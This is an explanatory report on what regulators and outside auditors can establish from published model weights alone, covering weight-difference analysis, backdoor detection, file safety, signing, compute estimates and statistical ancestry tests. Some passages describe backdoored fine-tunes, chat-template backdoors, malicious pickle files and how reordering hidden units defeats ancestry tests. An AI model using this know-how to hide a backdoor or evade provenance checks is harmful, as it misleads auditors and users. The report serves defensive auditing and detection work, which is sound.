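# What regulators and third parties can verify from released model weights alone

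## What an auditor holds when a model's weights are published

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the model predicts text well. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, most releases that people call "open source" include neither the training code nor the training data. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* estimates that open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) in 2025.

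The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) points out that once a model's weights are published, users can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass copies on, and the developer can neither withdraw access nor see what they do. Anyone who downloads the weights, whether a regulator, a university or a competitor, has the complete model and can inspect it without asking permission. "Auditor" here means any such outsider who wants to establish a safety-relevant fact: which model this is, whether it descends from another one, what later training changed, whether someone has planted hidden behaviour in it, or how capable it could become.

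### The parts of a model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. SmolLM2, a small model used in several experiments on backdoors, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Each token has a row in the embedding matrix, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that initially represents the token inside the model.

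From there the list travels through a stack of layers. Researchers call it the residual stream: one running vector for each position in the text, which every layer reads and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out the steps that merely rescale the vector:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

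Attention moves information between positions. Its query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and its value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each position separately. Its input matrices turn the residual vector into the activity of several thousand hidden units, and its output matrix turns that activity into a vector that is added to the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

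*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) divides the matrices in a layer into those that read from the residual stream (query, key, value and MLP input) and those that write to it (attention output and MLP output). An auditor would therefore start with the matrices that read to find a secret trigger word, and with the matrices that write to find the behaviour it sets off.

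### Base models, fine-tunes and the weight difference

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes some or all of its weights. This report calls any starting model the base model, though developers often reserve that term for the product of the first, longest stage of training. An auditor who has both models can compute the weight difference, ΔW, by subtracting a weight matrix of the base model from the same matrix of the fine-tuned model.

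Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives a difference, ΔW, that contains every change the fine-tune made to the weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the name "task vector" for this difference taken over all the weights at once. Adding the task vector back to the base gives the fine-tuned model again. The subtraction requires two models of the same architecture whose files list the hidden units in the same order.

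Many fine-tunes circulate in a compact form, the LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave the original matrix W₀ untouched and to train two thin matrices beside it, B and A, whose product serves as the change:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A share a width r, which caps the rank of the change, or the number of independent directions in it. In GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues worked with, an attention matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million numbers. At r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304. Adapting two of the attention matrices in each layer this way cut the file for one fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and they found that an r of one or two could be enough.

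A publisher can release the adapter as a separate small file or add BA to W₀ and release the merged model. The merged model shows no obvious sign that an adapter was used. An auditor who has the base weights can subtract them from the merged weights to recover the low-rank change. Without the base weights, the auditor has only a full-rank matrix that includes the adapter's small change.

### Breaking a change into directions, and directions into words

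A weight difference with millions of entries is unreadable as it stands. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For a writer matrix, Petrowitsch and colleagues interpret v as a pattern over the hidden units, u as the direction the layer adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ as the gain, or strength of the effect. The rank is the number of non-zero gains, so a LoRA adapter with r = 4 adds at most four pieces to each matrix.

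Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of two numbers and an MLP with two hidden units. Fine-tuning changes the MLP output matrix from rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) to rows (4, 1.6) and (4, 1.3), so the weight difference has rows (3, −0.4) and (4, 0.3). SVD splits this difference into two pieces. The first has gain 5 and writes the direction (0.6, 0.8) when the first hidden unit is active. The second has gain 0.5 and writes (−0.8, 0.6) when the second unit is active. The first piece is ten times as large, so it accounts for nearly all of the change.

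That direction still has no name. The unembedding matrix can supply one, because it holds a vector for every token. Multiply the direction by each token's vector, entry by entry, and add up the products:

| Token | Vector in the unembedding matrix | Score for (0.6, 0.8) | Score for (−0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| tax | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | 0.6 |

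The fine-tune seems to have made the model readier to write "river". The last column is there because SVD does not fix a sign: flipping both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged, so Petrowitsch and colleagues score each direction both ways and keep both lists. In a real model they also stretch the direction x to the length of a typical residual vector and apply the model's final normalisation before scoring. With d for the length of the list and W_U for the unembedding matrix, the formula is

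s(x) = W_U · norm(√d · x / ‖x‖)

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) gave the first general account of reading parameters by projecting them onto the vocabulary, without running the model. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its parameters, the top words described feelings about films.

The method depends on the assumption that a direction in the middle of the network reaches the output unaltered. This is often false, because later layers can rotate the direction, amplify it or mix it with others. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier findings that such readings are unreliable in early layers and useless throughout some model families. The method also applies only to directions in the residual stream, which means the output side of components that write to the stream and the input side of components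 that read from it. Finally, some behaviours don't correspond to any word. For example, fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests need not make it favour any particular token.

### Three levels of access

What an auditor can do with these tools depends on what else the auditor has. The following sections sort every method into three levels. "Static analysis" means analyzing the parameters mathematically without running the model on any text.

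| Level | What the auditor has | What the auditor runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One published release | Nothing |
| 2 | The release, plus a trusted reference or other public models | At most the reference, never the suspect model |
| 3 | The release, with or without a reference | The suspect model, on a few ordinary inputs |

Publication guarantees only Level 1, which gives an auditor little to work with. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that SVD can be applied directly to a model's weights, without subtracting those of a base model. However, the strongest directions in a raw weight matrix mostly reflect everything the model has learned. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that Zhong and Raghunathan's results varied widely between models when they skipped the subtraction.

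A trusted reference is a base model, or a set of clean fine-tunes, that the auditor has reason to believe is unmodified. The base alone may not be enough. Khilar took two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of one base, scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each fine-tune's weight difference from the base acted on it, and found that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78. Most of what looked specific to one fine-tune came from the base. Khilar's remedy is to collect about five clean fine-tunes and check whether a token's score for the suspect model is unusual compared with its scores for them. This procedure runs the base to measure each token's representation at a given layer, but it does not run the suspect model.

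Level 2 depends on the base model being trustworthy. If someone tampered with the base before the fine-tune, both models contain the tampering, and subtraction cancels it. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that the base is benign and look only for what changed afterwards.

Level 3 takes little compute. One published method averages the two models' internal activity over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, and another compares their next-token scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. Khilar objects to running the suspect because it means executing untrusted software on guessed inputs. The guessing seems the more serious problem, since an isolated machine contains most of the danger, while ordinary text may never contain the trigger, however much of it is used. Later sections include level 3 results for comparison, to show what an auditor misses by not running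 the model. An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies has less access than any of these levels provides, and Casper and others have argued that this black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit.

At all three levels, the auditor lacks the training data and so cannot use some of the older defences against poisoned models, which search the training set for poisoned examples. The auditor also cannot repeat the training run to check whether the stated data would produce the published weights.

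An auditor also needs a budget for elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Elicitation matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation at the time of use. It mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. Released weights that perform modestly in one test can therefore perform much better after more elicitation. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned copies adversarially and reported that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds. Besides the weights, such a test requires data, skill and computing power well beyond what it takes to run a few ordinary inputs.

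### Proof, statistical evidence and suspicion

Some findings can be calculated directly from the weights, such as whether two matrices are identical or whether a weight difference has rank 4. Anyone who repeats the calculation must get the same answer, and the sections below call such findings "proof". Statistical evidence is weaker. It is a measurement that would be rare among models without the suspected property, and somebody has measured how rare. Suspicion rests on a lead with no known error rate, such as an odd word at the top of a token list. Such leads can easily mislead. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers, and one of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless controls.

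A test's true positive rate is the share of bad models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good models it flags by mistake. Suppose a test flags 90% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones. On a hosting site with 10,000 fine-tunes, ten of them backdoored, it would flag nine backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so about one in twelve flagged models would be backdoored.

Both rates depend on where the auditor sets the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the test's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad model scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. An auditor cannot work out from a high AUC where to set the threshold for a model family on which the test has never been tried.

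Sample sizes in this field are often tiny. Khilar reports that a version of one test flagged none of six clean models. That is a good sign, but at 95% confidence the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, some innocent explanation, were true. In ancestry tests, the null hypothesis is typically that two models were trained independently. The probability that the models are unrelated also depends on how plausible a link was beforehand, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean that this probability is one in a thousand. Running more tests also produces more false positives. An auditor who checks all 49,152 tokens in SmolLM2's vocabulary at a threshold of 0.01 should expect about 490 hits by chance.

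Negative results need the most care. An auditor can show that something is absent when the property is narrow and the reference is sound. For example, if every entry of ΔW is zero, the release contains nothing that the base did not. No such check exists for a backdoor in a model that has been fine-tuned. A true positive rate of 90% describes the backdoors that researchers built for their experiment, and an attacker can build a different kind. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can be complete and that detectors can only be compared on a given class of backdoors. A clean result means that the auditor did not find that class of backdoor with that method.

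## What the files establish: identity, size, architecture and training compute

A release on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, is a folder that usually contains weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template, and sometimes program code. An auditor with only this folder can answer several questions exactly, without working out what any of the weights do.

### Weight files

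Opening a weight file can run malicious code if the format allows it. Many releases use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) describes a pickle file as a list of instructions that can import and call almost any Python function. Attackers have uploaded models that steal passwords or open a remote connection when loaded. TorchScript and H5 files can also run code on loading. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle file. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions, but it cannot open at least one file in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories examined in *PickleBall*.

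Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file consists of a header and raw numbers, with nothing to execute. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, an external security audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on Hugging Face's site. But publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file in the folder, and the two copies may not match. An auditor should find out which one people load.

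The header gives the name, number type and shape of every tensor (a block of numbers, such as a weight matrix). Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains how to fetch the header with a few small web requests, without downloading the weights. Multiplying each tensor's dimensions together and adding up the results gives the parameter count. BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, has 176,247,271,424 parameters in a 16-bit format. A model's parameter count also limits how much knowledge it can store. The tensor names include layer numbers, so an auditor can count the layers too.

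Some of the numbers in a file are not trained parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20,554,568,208 16-bit numbers and 184,549,376 8-bit integers. The integer count is exactly 44 × 2,048 × 2,048, which matches one fixed mask for each of the model's 44 layers. These masks stop tokens from attending to later ones. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8's embedding matrix has 248,320 rows for a vocabulary of 248,077 tokens. The other 243 rows are padding. Precision can also vary within one release. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash uses an 8-bit format but keeps its embedding and unembedding matrices at 16 bits.

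### Configuration, tokenizer, chat template and code

The configuration file holds settings that the software needs to run the weights. An auditor can check some of these settings against the tensor shapes, but not others. For example, a model with a 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix could have either 32 attention heads of width 128 or 64 heads of width 64.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a configuration setting determines how many parameters are active for each token. Each layer of such a model has many MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. Suppose a model has 10 billion shared parameters and 64 experts per layer, and each expert adds 1 billion parameters across all layers. The header gives the total, 74 billion. If the configuration specifies four experts per token, 14 billion parameters are active for any one token. Changing that setting to eight raises the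 active count to 18 billion without changing the weights. The active count therefore can't be established from the weights alone, because it also depends on a configuration file that anyone can edit.

The tokenizer file gives the exact vocabulary, and *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) uses such vocabularies to estimate what was in the training data. The chat template is the text pattern that software wraps around a user's messages before the model receives them. GGUF, a format designed for fast loading, stores the template in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that anyone can change the template with ordinary file-editing tools, without training the model. Two releases with identical weights can therefore behave differently, but an auditor can compare the two templates because they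 are readable text.

Code bundled with the weights needs a proper review because, if the user permits it, it runs on loading with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. Developers who invent a new kind of layer often have to ship Python code that applies the weights, because standard software can't. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code out of 2,107,935 (1.74%), including prominent releases such as DeepSeek-R1. They also tried the scanners that Hugging Face uses for uploaded models. These reported nothing in the code that loading would run, since they mainly look for malicious content inside weight files. Bandit, a general scanner for Python code, found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, though most of its findings were minor.

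### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. If the auditor's copy and the developer's copy have the same hash, they are identical. A mismatch is much less informative, because altering one weight changes the hash as completely as substituting a different model. Converting a pickle file to safetensors also changes the hash, though it can leave every weight unchanged. If the hashes differ, the auditor can load both copies and subtract the weights of one from those of the other.

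An attacker who can replace a model in a folder can also replace a hash posted beside it. A digital signature addresses this because the developer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models. The signer lists the hash of every file in the bundle and signs the list. If the list includes the configuration, tokenizer and template, a change to any of them makes the check fail, even when the weights are intact.

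Checking the signature also requires knowing whose key made it. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the signer can log in to an existing account instead of managing a key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a verifier entering the identity and login provider that the signature should carry. OpenSSF, the foundation behind OMS, describes a prototype in which the hosting site signs each upload with the uploader's account. Such a signature proves which account uploaded the model, but that account may not belong to whoever trained it.

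Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue with OMS, while IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share with others, although some of its provisions for developers are, according to the standard, less applicable to open-source models.

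A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not. In 2020 attackers inserted malware into SolarWinds' network software before the company signed its updates, so customers who checked the signature saw nothing wrong. Google (2025) argues for signing because models are "an uninspectable collection of weights". On that view, users can learn from a signature whom they are trusting, which is useful mainly because they can't check the contents themselves.

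Model files with matching hashes can still behave differently. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. Different chips and programs add in different orders, and *Grounded Inference* (2026) reports that changing only the software that runs a model can move its benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated that files with matching hashes can behave differently on different hardware. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, can also change a release's behaviour. An audit must therefore name the precision, hardware and software it covers. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes signing the quantised weights as well as the full-precision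 ones.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. It matters to regulators because the EU's AI Act, for one, presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The usual estimate comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The formula leaves out part of the attention calculation, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, puts at typically less than 10% of the total for the models it covers. For a mixture-of-experts model, *UberWeb* (2026) takes N to be the number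 of active parameters. Using the total number of parameters instead would overstate the compute of the invented model above more than fivefold.

For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴. With 24 trillion tokens it is about 1.0 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's line. The two releases could have the same configuration, tokenizer and header, and weight files of the same size. *UberWeb* gives a similar spread for two real models with 8 billion parameters each:

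| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, shorter training | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 140 GB |
| Invented model, longer training | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 140 GB |
| Llama, 8B version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 16 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 16 GB |

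The parameter count in the header is still enough to make crossing 10²⁵ FLOP implausible for very small models, at least in the main training run. A dense model with 1 billion parameters would need about 1,670 trillion tokens, some 46 times the largest figure in *UberWeb*'s table. One with 70 billion parameters would need about 23.8 trillion, which is well within current practice, so for large models the answer depends on D, the number of training tokens.

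D has to come from the developer. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions for models on Hugging Face, reconstructs D from the number of training steps, the number of devices, the batch size and the length of the texts, as reported in model cards, documentation and papers. Even a correct D would leave out some of the compute. The published files contain no trace of runs that the developer abandoned. They also don't record how many attempts a model generated during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones. Generating each token takes about 2N operations, even in attempts that the developer throws away.

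### Can the weights reveal the number of training tokens?

The closest published method is the one Zhang and colleagues applied to Qwen3.8 and three other models. Training moves a token's row in the embedding matrix away from its starting value, so the row's length, or norm, gives some information about how often the token occurred. Padding tokens never occur in text, so their rows serve as the zero point. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm is 0.23 for padding rows and 0.93 for ordinary tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimated the frequency of ordinary tokens from 540 megabytes of public text, plotted it against norm, and used the curve to estimate the frequency of 256 tokens that each stand for a single byte.

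Thirteen byte values cannot occur in valid text, and in all four models exactly those thirteen rows were still at their starting norm. The frequency estimates were less precise. They agreed with the public text to within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B and about 12% for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, but at high frequencies the curve bends back on itself, earlier in some models than in others. More importantly, the method estimates each token's share of the training data, not the total number of tokens. Qwen3.8's developer has published no total, so Zhang and colleagues used the 36 trillion tokens reported for the older Qwen3 to illustrate the scale.

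Norms of whole weight matrices are no better for estimating how many tokens a model was trained on. *Diffract* (2026) found that they peak at around 100 billion training tokens, so the same norm can occur before or after the peak. They are also easy to manipulate. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) give the example of a simple two-layer network in which multiplying the first layer's weights by ten and dividing the second's by ten changes both norms but not the output.

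Another candidate, alpha, describes the shape of the distribution of a matrix's squared singular values and is unaffected by rescaling. *SETOL* (2025) treats a layer with an alpha between 2 and 6 as well fitted and a higher value as a sign of too little training. By this measure, every layer of Falcon-40B is well fitted, but many layers of Llama-65B are not. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the idea on 100 small image classifiers by resetting single layers to their initial values or to new random ones. Many networks remained accurate even though alpha left the 2 to 6 range, and some whose accuracy collapsed kept an alpha of around 5. Alpha also proved unreliable in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. These results are strong evidence against using alpha to certify how well a developer trained a model, let alone for how long.

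Models can learn from examples to infer some training details from a small network's weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image classifiers in known ways, saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights, and built other networks that could identify features of the training set-up from a short run of consecutive weights. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) predicted training settings and test accuracy in a similar way. Doing the same for token counts at 70 billion parameters would require many models of that size with known and varied training lengths, which would be enormously expensive. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), which tries to recover fine-tuning data, assumes that the number of training steps is known. No published method appears to estimate a large language model's total training tokens from its weights.

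For outsiders to check the figure, a developer has to publish much more. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run in which anyone can recompute any step of the first stage of training on ordinary hardware and get the same result bit for bit, whether on an NVIDIA chip or an Apple laptop. Recomputing a step requires the weights from just before it, the data used in it and the exact training code.

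## Testing whether two models share an ancestor

Outsiders can determine a model's ancestry far more reliably than how long it was trained. Training starts from random numbers, and the finished weights retain enough of them to show whether two models had the same starting point. This matters for safety because a flaw or backdoor in a base model can pass to its descendants, whose publishers may not admit where they got their weights. Auditors also need to identify the right base model before they can subtract its weights from those of a suspect release.

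Two models share an ancestor here if their weights descend from the same earlier weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as independent if they started from separately drawn random weights, even if their developers used identical data or trained one model on the other's outputs (distillation).

### Why descendants keep their parent's arrangement

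The hidden units of an MLP have no natural order. If a developer swaps units 1 and 2, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the output stays the same, because the layer adds up the contributions of all its units. Each MLP layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, which can be arranged in 11,008 factorial equivalent orders. The random starting weights determine which of these orders a model ends up with. If two models started from different random weights, unit 57 in a layer of one has no more in common with unit 57 in the same layer of the other than with any other unit in that layer, even if both models learned from the same text.

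Fine-tuning changes the weights but doesn't tend to reorder the units. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, give a mathematical argument for a related symmetry, rotations of the residual stream. Training moves the weights in directions that reduce the model's error. A rotation that leaves the output unchanged can't reduce the error, so training doesn't tend to rotate the model. The argument is exact only for some training algorithms. It doesn't strictly cover the widely used AdamW, but Zhang and Goldstein report strong results even for models trained with AdamW on trillions of additional tokens.

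### The permutation test

Zhu and colleagues built a statistical test on the arbitrary order of the units. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. In its simplest form, the test has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights, summed over all layers.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of the first model at random, in a way that leaves its output unchanged, and measure the distance from this copy to the second model.
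3. Repeat the shuffle T times.
4. Count how many shuffled copies are at least as close to the second model as the original is.

Leaving aside ties, which the test breaks at random, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies at least as close) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, the original order of units is one random order among many, so the original is no more likely than any of its shuffled copies to be the closest to the second model. If one model descends from the other, their units line up, and every shuffle breaks the match.

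The p-value is exact under two assumptions. The random starting weights must be equally likely in any order, and the training algorithm must treat all hidden units alike, so that shuffling them before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards. Standard starting weights and common algorithms such as Adam satisfy both assumptions, but an algorithm that gave each unit a different learning rate according to its position would violate the second. The test needs no assumption about the training data, but both models must have the same architecture.

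Both assumptions concern only the first model. A developer who knows how it trained its own model can therefore test a stranger's model without trusting the stranger. Nothing the stranger does to an independently trained model can raise the rate of false positives. However, a stranger who copied the weights can shuffle the units, and the test will miss the shared ancestry.

Suppose an auditor makes 99 shuffled copies of the original model. The distance from the original to the suspect is 40, and the distances from the copies to the suspect range from 95 to 105. No copy is as close as the original, so p = 1/100 = 0.01. If 30 copies had been closer, p would have been 31/100 = 0.31. With 99 copies, p can't fall below 0.01, however obvious the match. A p-value of 0.01 is too weak for an auditor who compares one suspect with many candidates. Reaching one in a million would take 999,999 copies,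 each requiring another comparison of billions of weights.

### Matching the hidden units

Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit by using a measure whose distribution for independent models can be calculated in advance. They represent each hidden unit by its row in the up-projection matrix, one of the MLP's input matrices. They then compute the cosine similarity between every row in one model and every row in the other. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An algorithm then pairs the two models' units one to one to maximize the total similarity.

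In a descendant, most units should pair with the unit at the same position in the parent. In an independent model, the pairing is a random shuffle. The Spearman rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order. With h hidden units and d for the difference between a unit's position and its partner's,

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

An invented layer with five units illustrates the difference:

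| Second model | Partner of unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −0.3 |

A standard formula converts r into a p-value:

t = r√((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

The p-value is the chance that a t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds t. With h = 11,008 units, even a weak correlation of 0.1 gives a t of about 10.5 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. Calculating the p-value this way takes one round of matching and no shuffled copies.

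The auditor can also combine p-values from different layers. Shuffling the units in one layer doesn't affect any other layer, so the p-values are independent, and Fisher's method can merge them by adding their logarithms. If each of 32 layers had an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 2 in 100 million.

This version needs only the two sets of weights, so it is static analysis. Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that represents each unit by its activity on random tokens, which requires running both models.

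### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. Public documentation shows that 69 pairs are related and 141 are not. Both matching tests gave every related pair a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could reliably represent. The distance test gave them all 0.01, the lowest p-value possible with 99 copies. For unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread between 0 and 1, as they should be. For example, the weight-matching test gave 0.60 for Llama 2 and the original Llama.

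The related models included Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Among larger models, the test linked Llama-2-70B to Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, again with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The p-value for Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same architecture but started from different random weights, was 0.57.

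Comparing the models' outputs would have been misleading here, because Code Llama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than two independently trained models did. Raw distances between weights can also mislead, since earlier researchers had found that some related pairs of models lie further apart than some unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the distance was informative in their test because they compared it with the distances for shuffled copies of the same model.

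Two independently trained models might look related because they learned in the same way from the same data. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The weight-matching test gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so the shared data did not cause a false positive.

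Querying a model gives weaker evidence than comparing weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends random prompts to a suspect model and checks whether its next token matches a candidate parent's more often than it matches those of unrelated control models. On benchmarks with over 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it flagged 80–90% of all related pairs. The test needs only query access, whereas an auditor of an open-weight model can also examine the weights.

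### Reordered units and changed architectures

Because anyone can reorder the hidden units of a copied model, Zhu and colleagues also designed a test that doesn't depend on the order of the units. It uses the two input matrices in the MLPs of Llama-style models, the gate and the up-projection. The layer multiplies the activations from these matrices unit by unit, so anyone who reorders one matrix has to reorder the other in the same way or the output will change.

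The robust test pairs the hidden units of the two models twice, once by gate activity and once by up-projection activity, and then computes the rank correlation between the two pairings. If one model descends from the other, the pairings agree because both recover the same reordering of the units. If the models are independent, the pairings are unrelated.

This test has two disadvantages. It requires the third level of access because it runs both models on ordinary text, and it has no exact p-value because Zhu and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that the two matrices cannot be reordered separately without changing the output. In practice the score behaved like a p-value. It was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs and was at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all 69 related ones. However, the 141 pairs come from only a handful of separately trained base models,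 so they are weaker evidence than 141 unconnected trials. One of the four comparisons between the twin OLMo models scored 0.027, and a score that low would occur by chance in about one in ten sets of four comparisons.

To imitate a determined attacker, Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced its 32 MLP layers one at a time with freshly initialised layers of twice the width. They trained each new layer to reproduce the old one's output. Every new layer still matched its counterpart in Llama 2. The weakest match, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, was in a layer where the retraining had failed to reproduce the original well. Retraining every layer at once would be a harder test.

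The robust test can also compare any layer in one model with any layer in another, which shows what a developer kept when it made a smaller model. Meta had reported that it made Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, that is, by removing parts of it. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of the large model with every layer of the small ones and counted scores below 0.0001 as matches:

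| Smaller model | Layers | Layers matched to the larger model | What the matches show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 28 | Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the original 32 are missing |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 13 | Layers 12 to 14 of the small model have no clear source |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | 16 | 16 | The first 15 layers and the last one remain |

The test for the 3B model compares 896 pairs of layers, so a threshold of 0.0001 should produce about 0.09 false matches. Within the first layer, Meta cut the number of hidden units from 14,336 to 8,192, and the remaining units came from all parts of the original layer.

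Testing matrices individually can also reveal partial copying that a single yes or no for the whole model would hide. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. In its first layer, the weight-matching test gave 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the attention query matrix but 0.52 and 0.72 for the MLP's input matrices.

### Weight fingerprints

A weight fingerprint condenses a model's weights into a smaller object that an auditor can compare across models. HuRef (2024), one of the first for language models, multiplies certain weight matrices together so that simple rearrangements of the weights cancel out, and measures the cosine similarity of the products. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler method, which computes the standard deviation of each attention matrix, plots it layer by layer, and correlates the resulting curves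 for two models.

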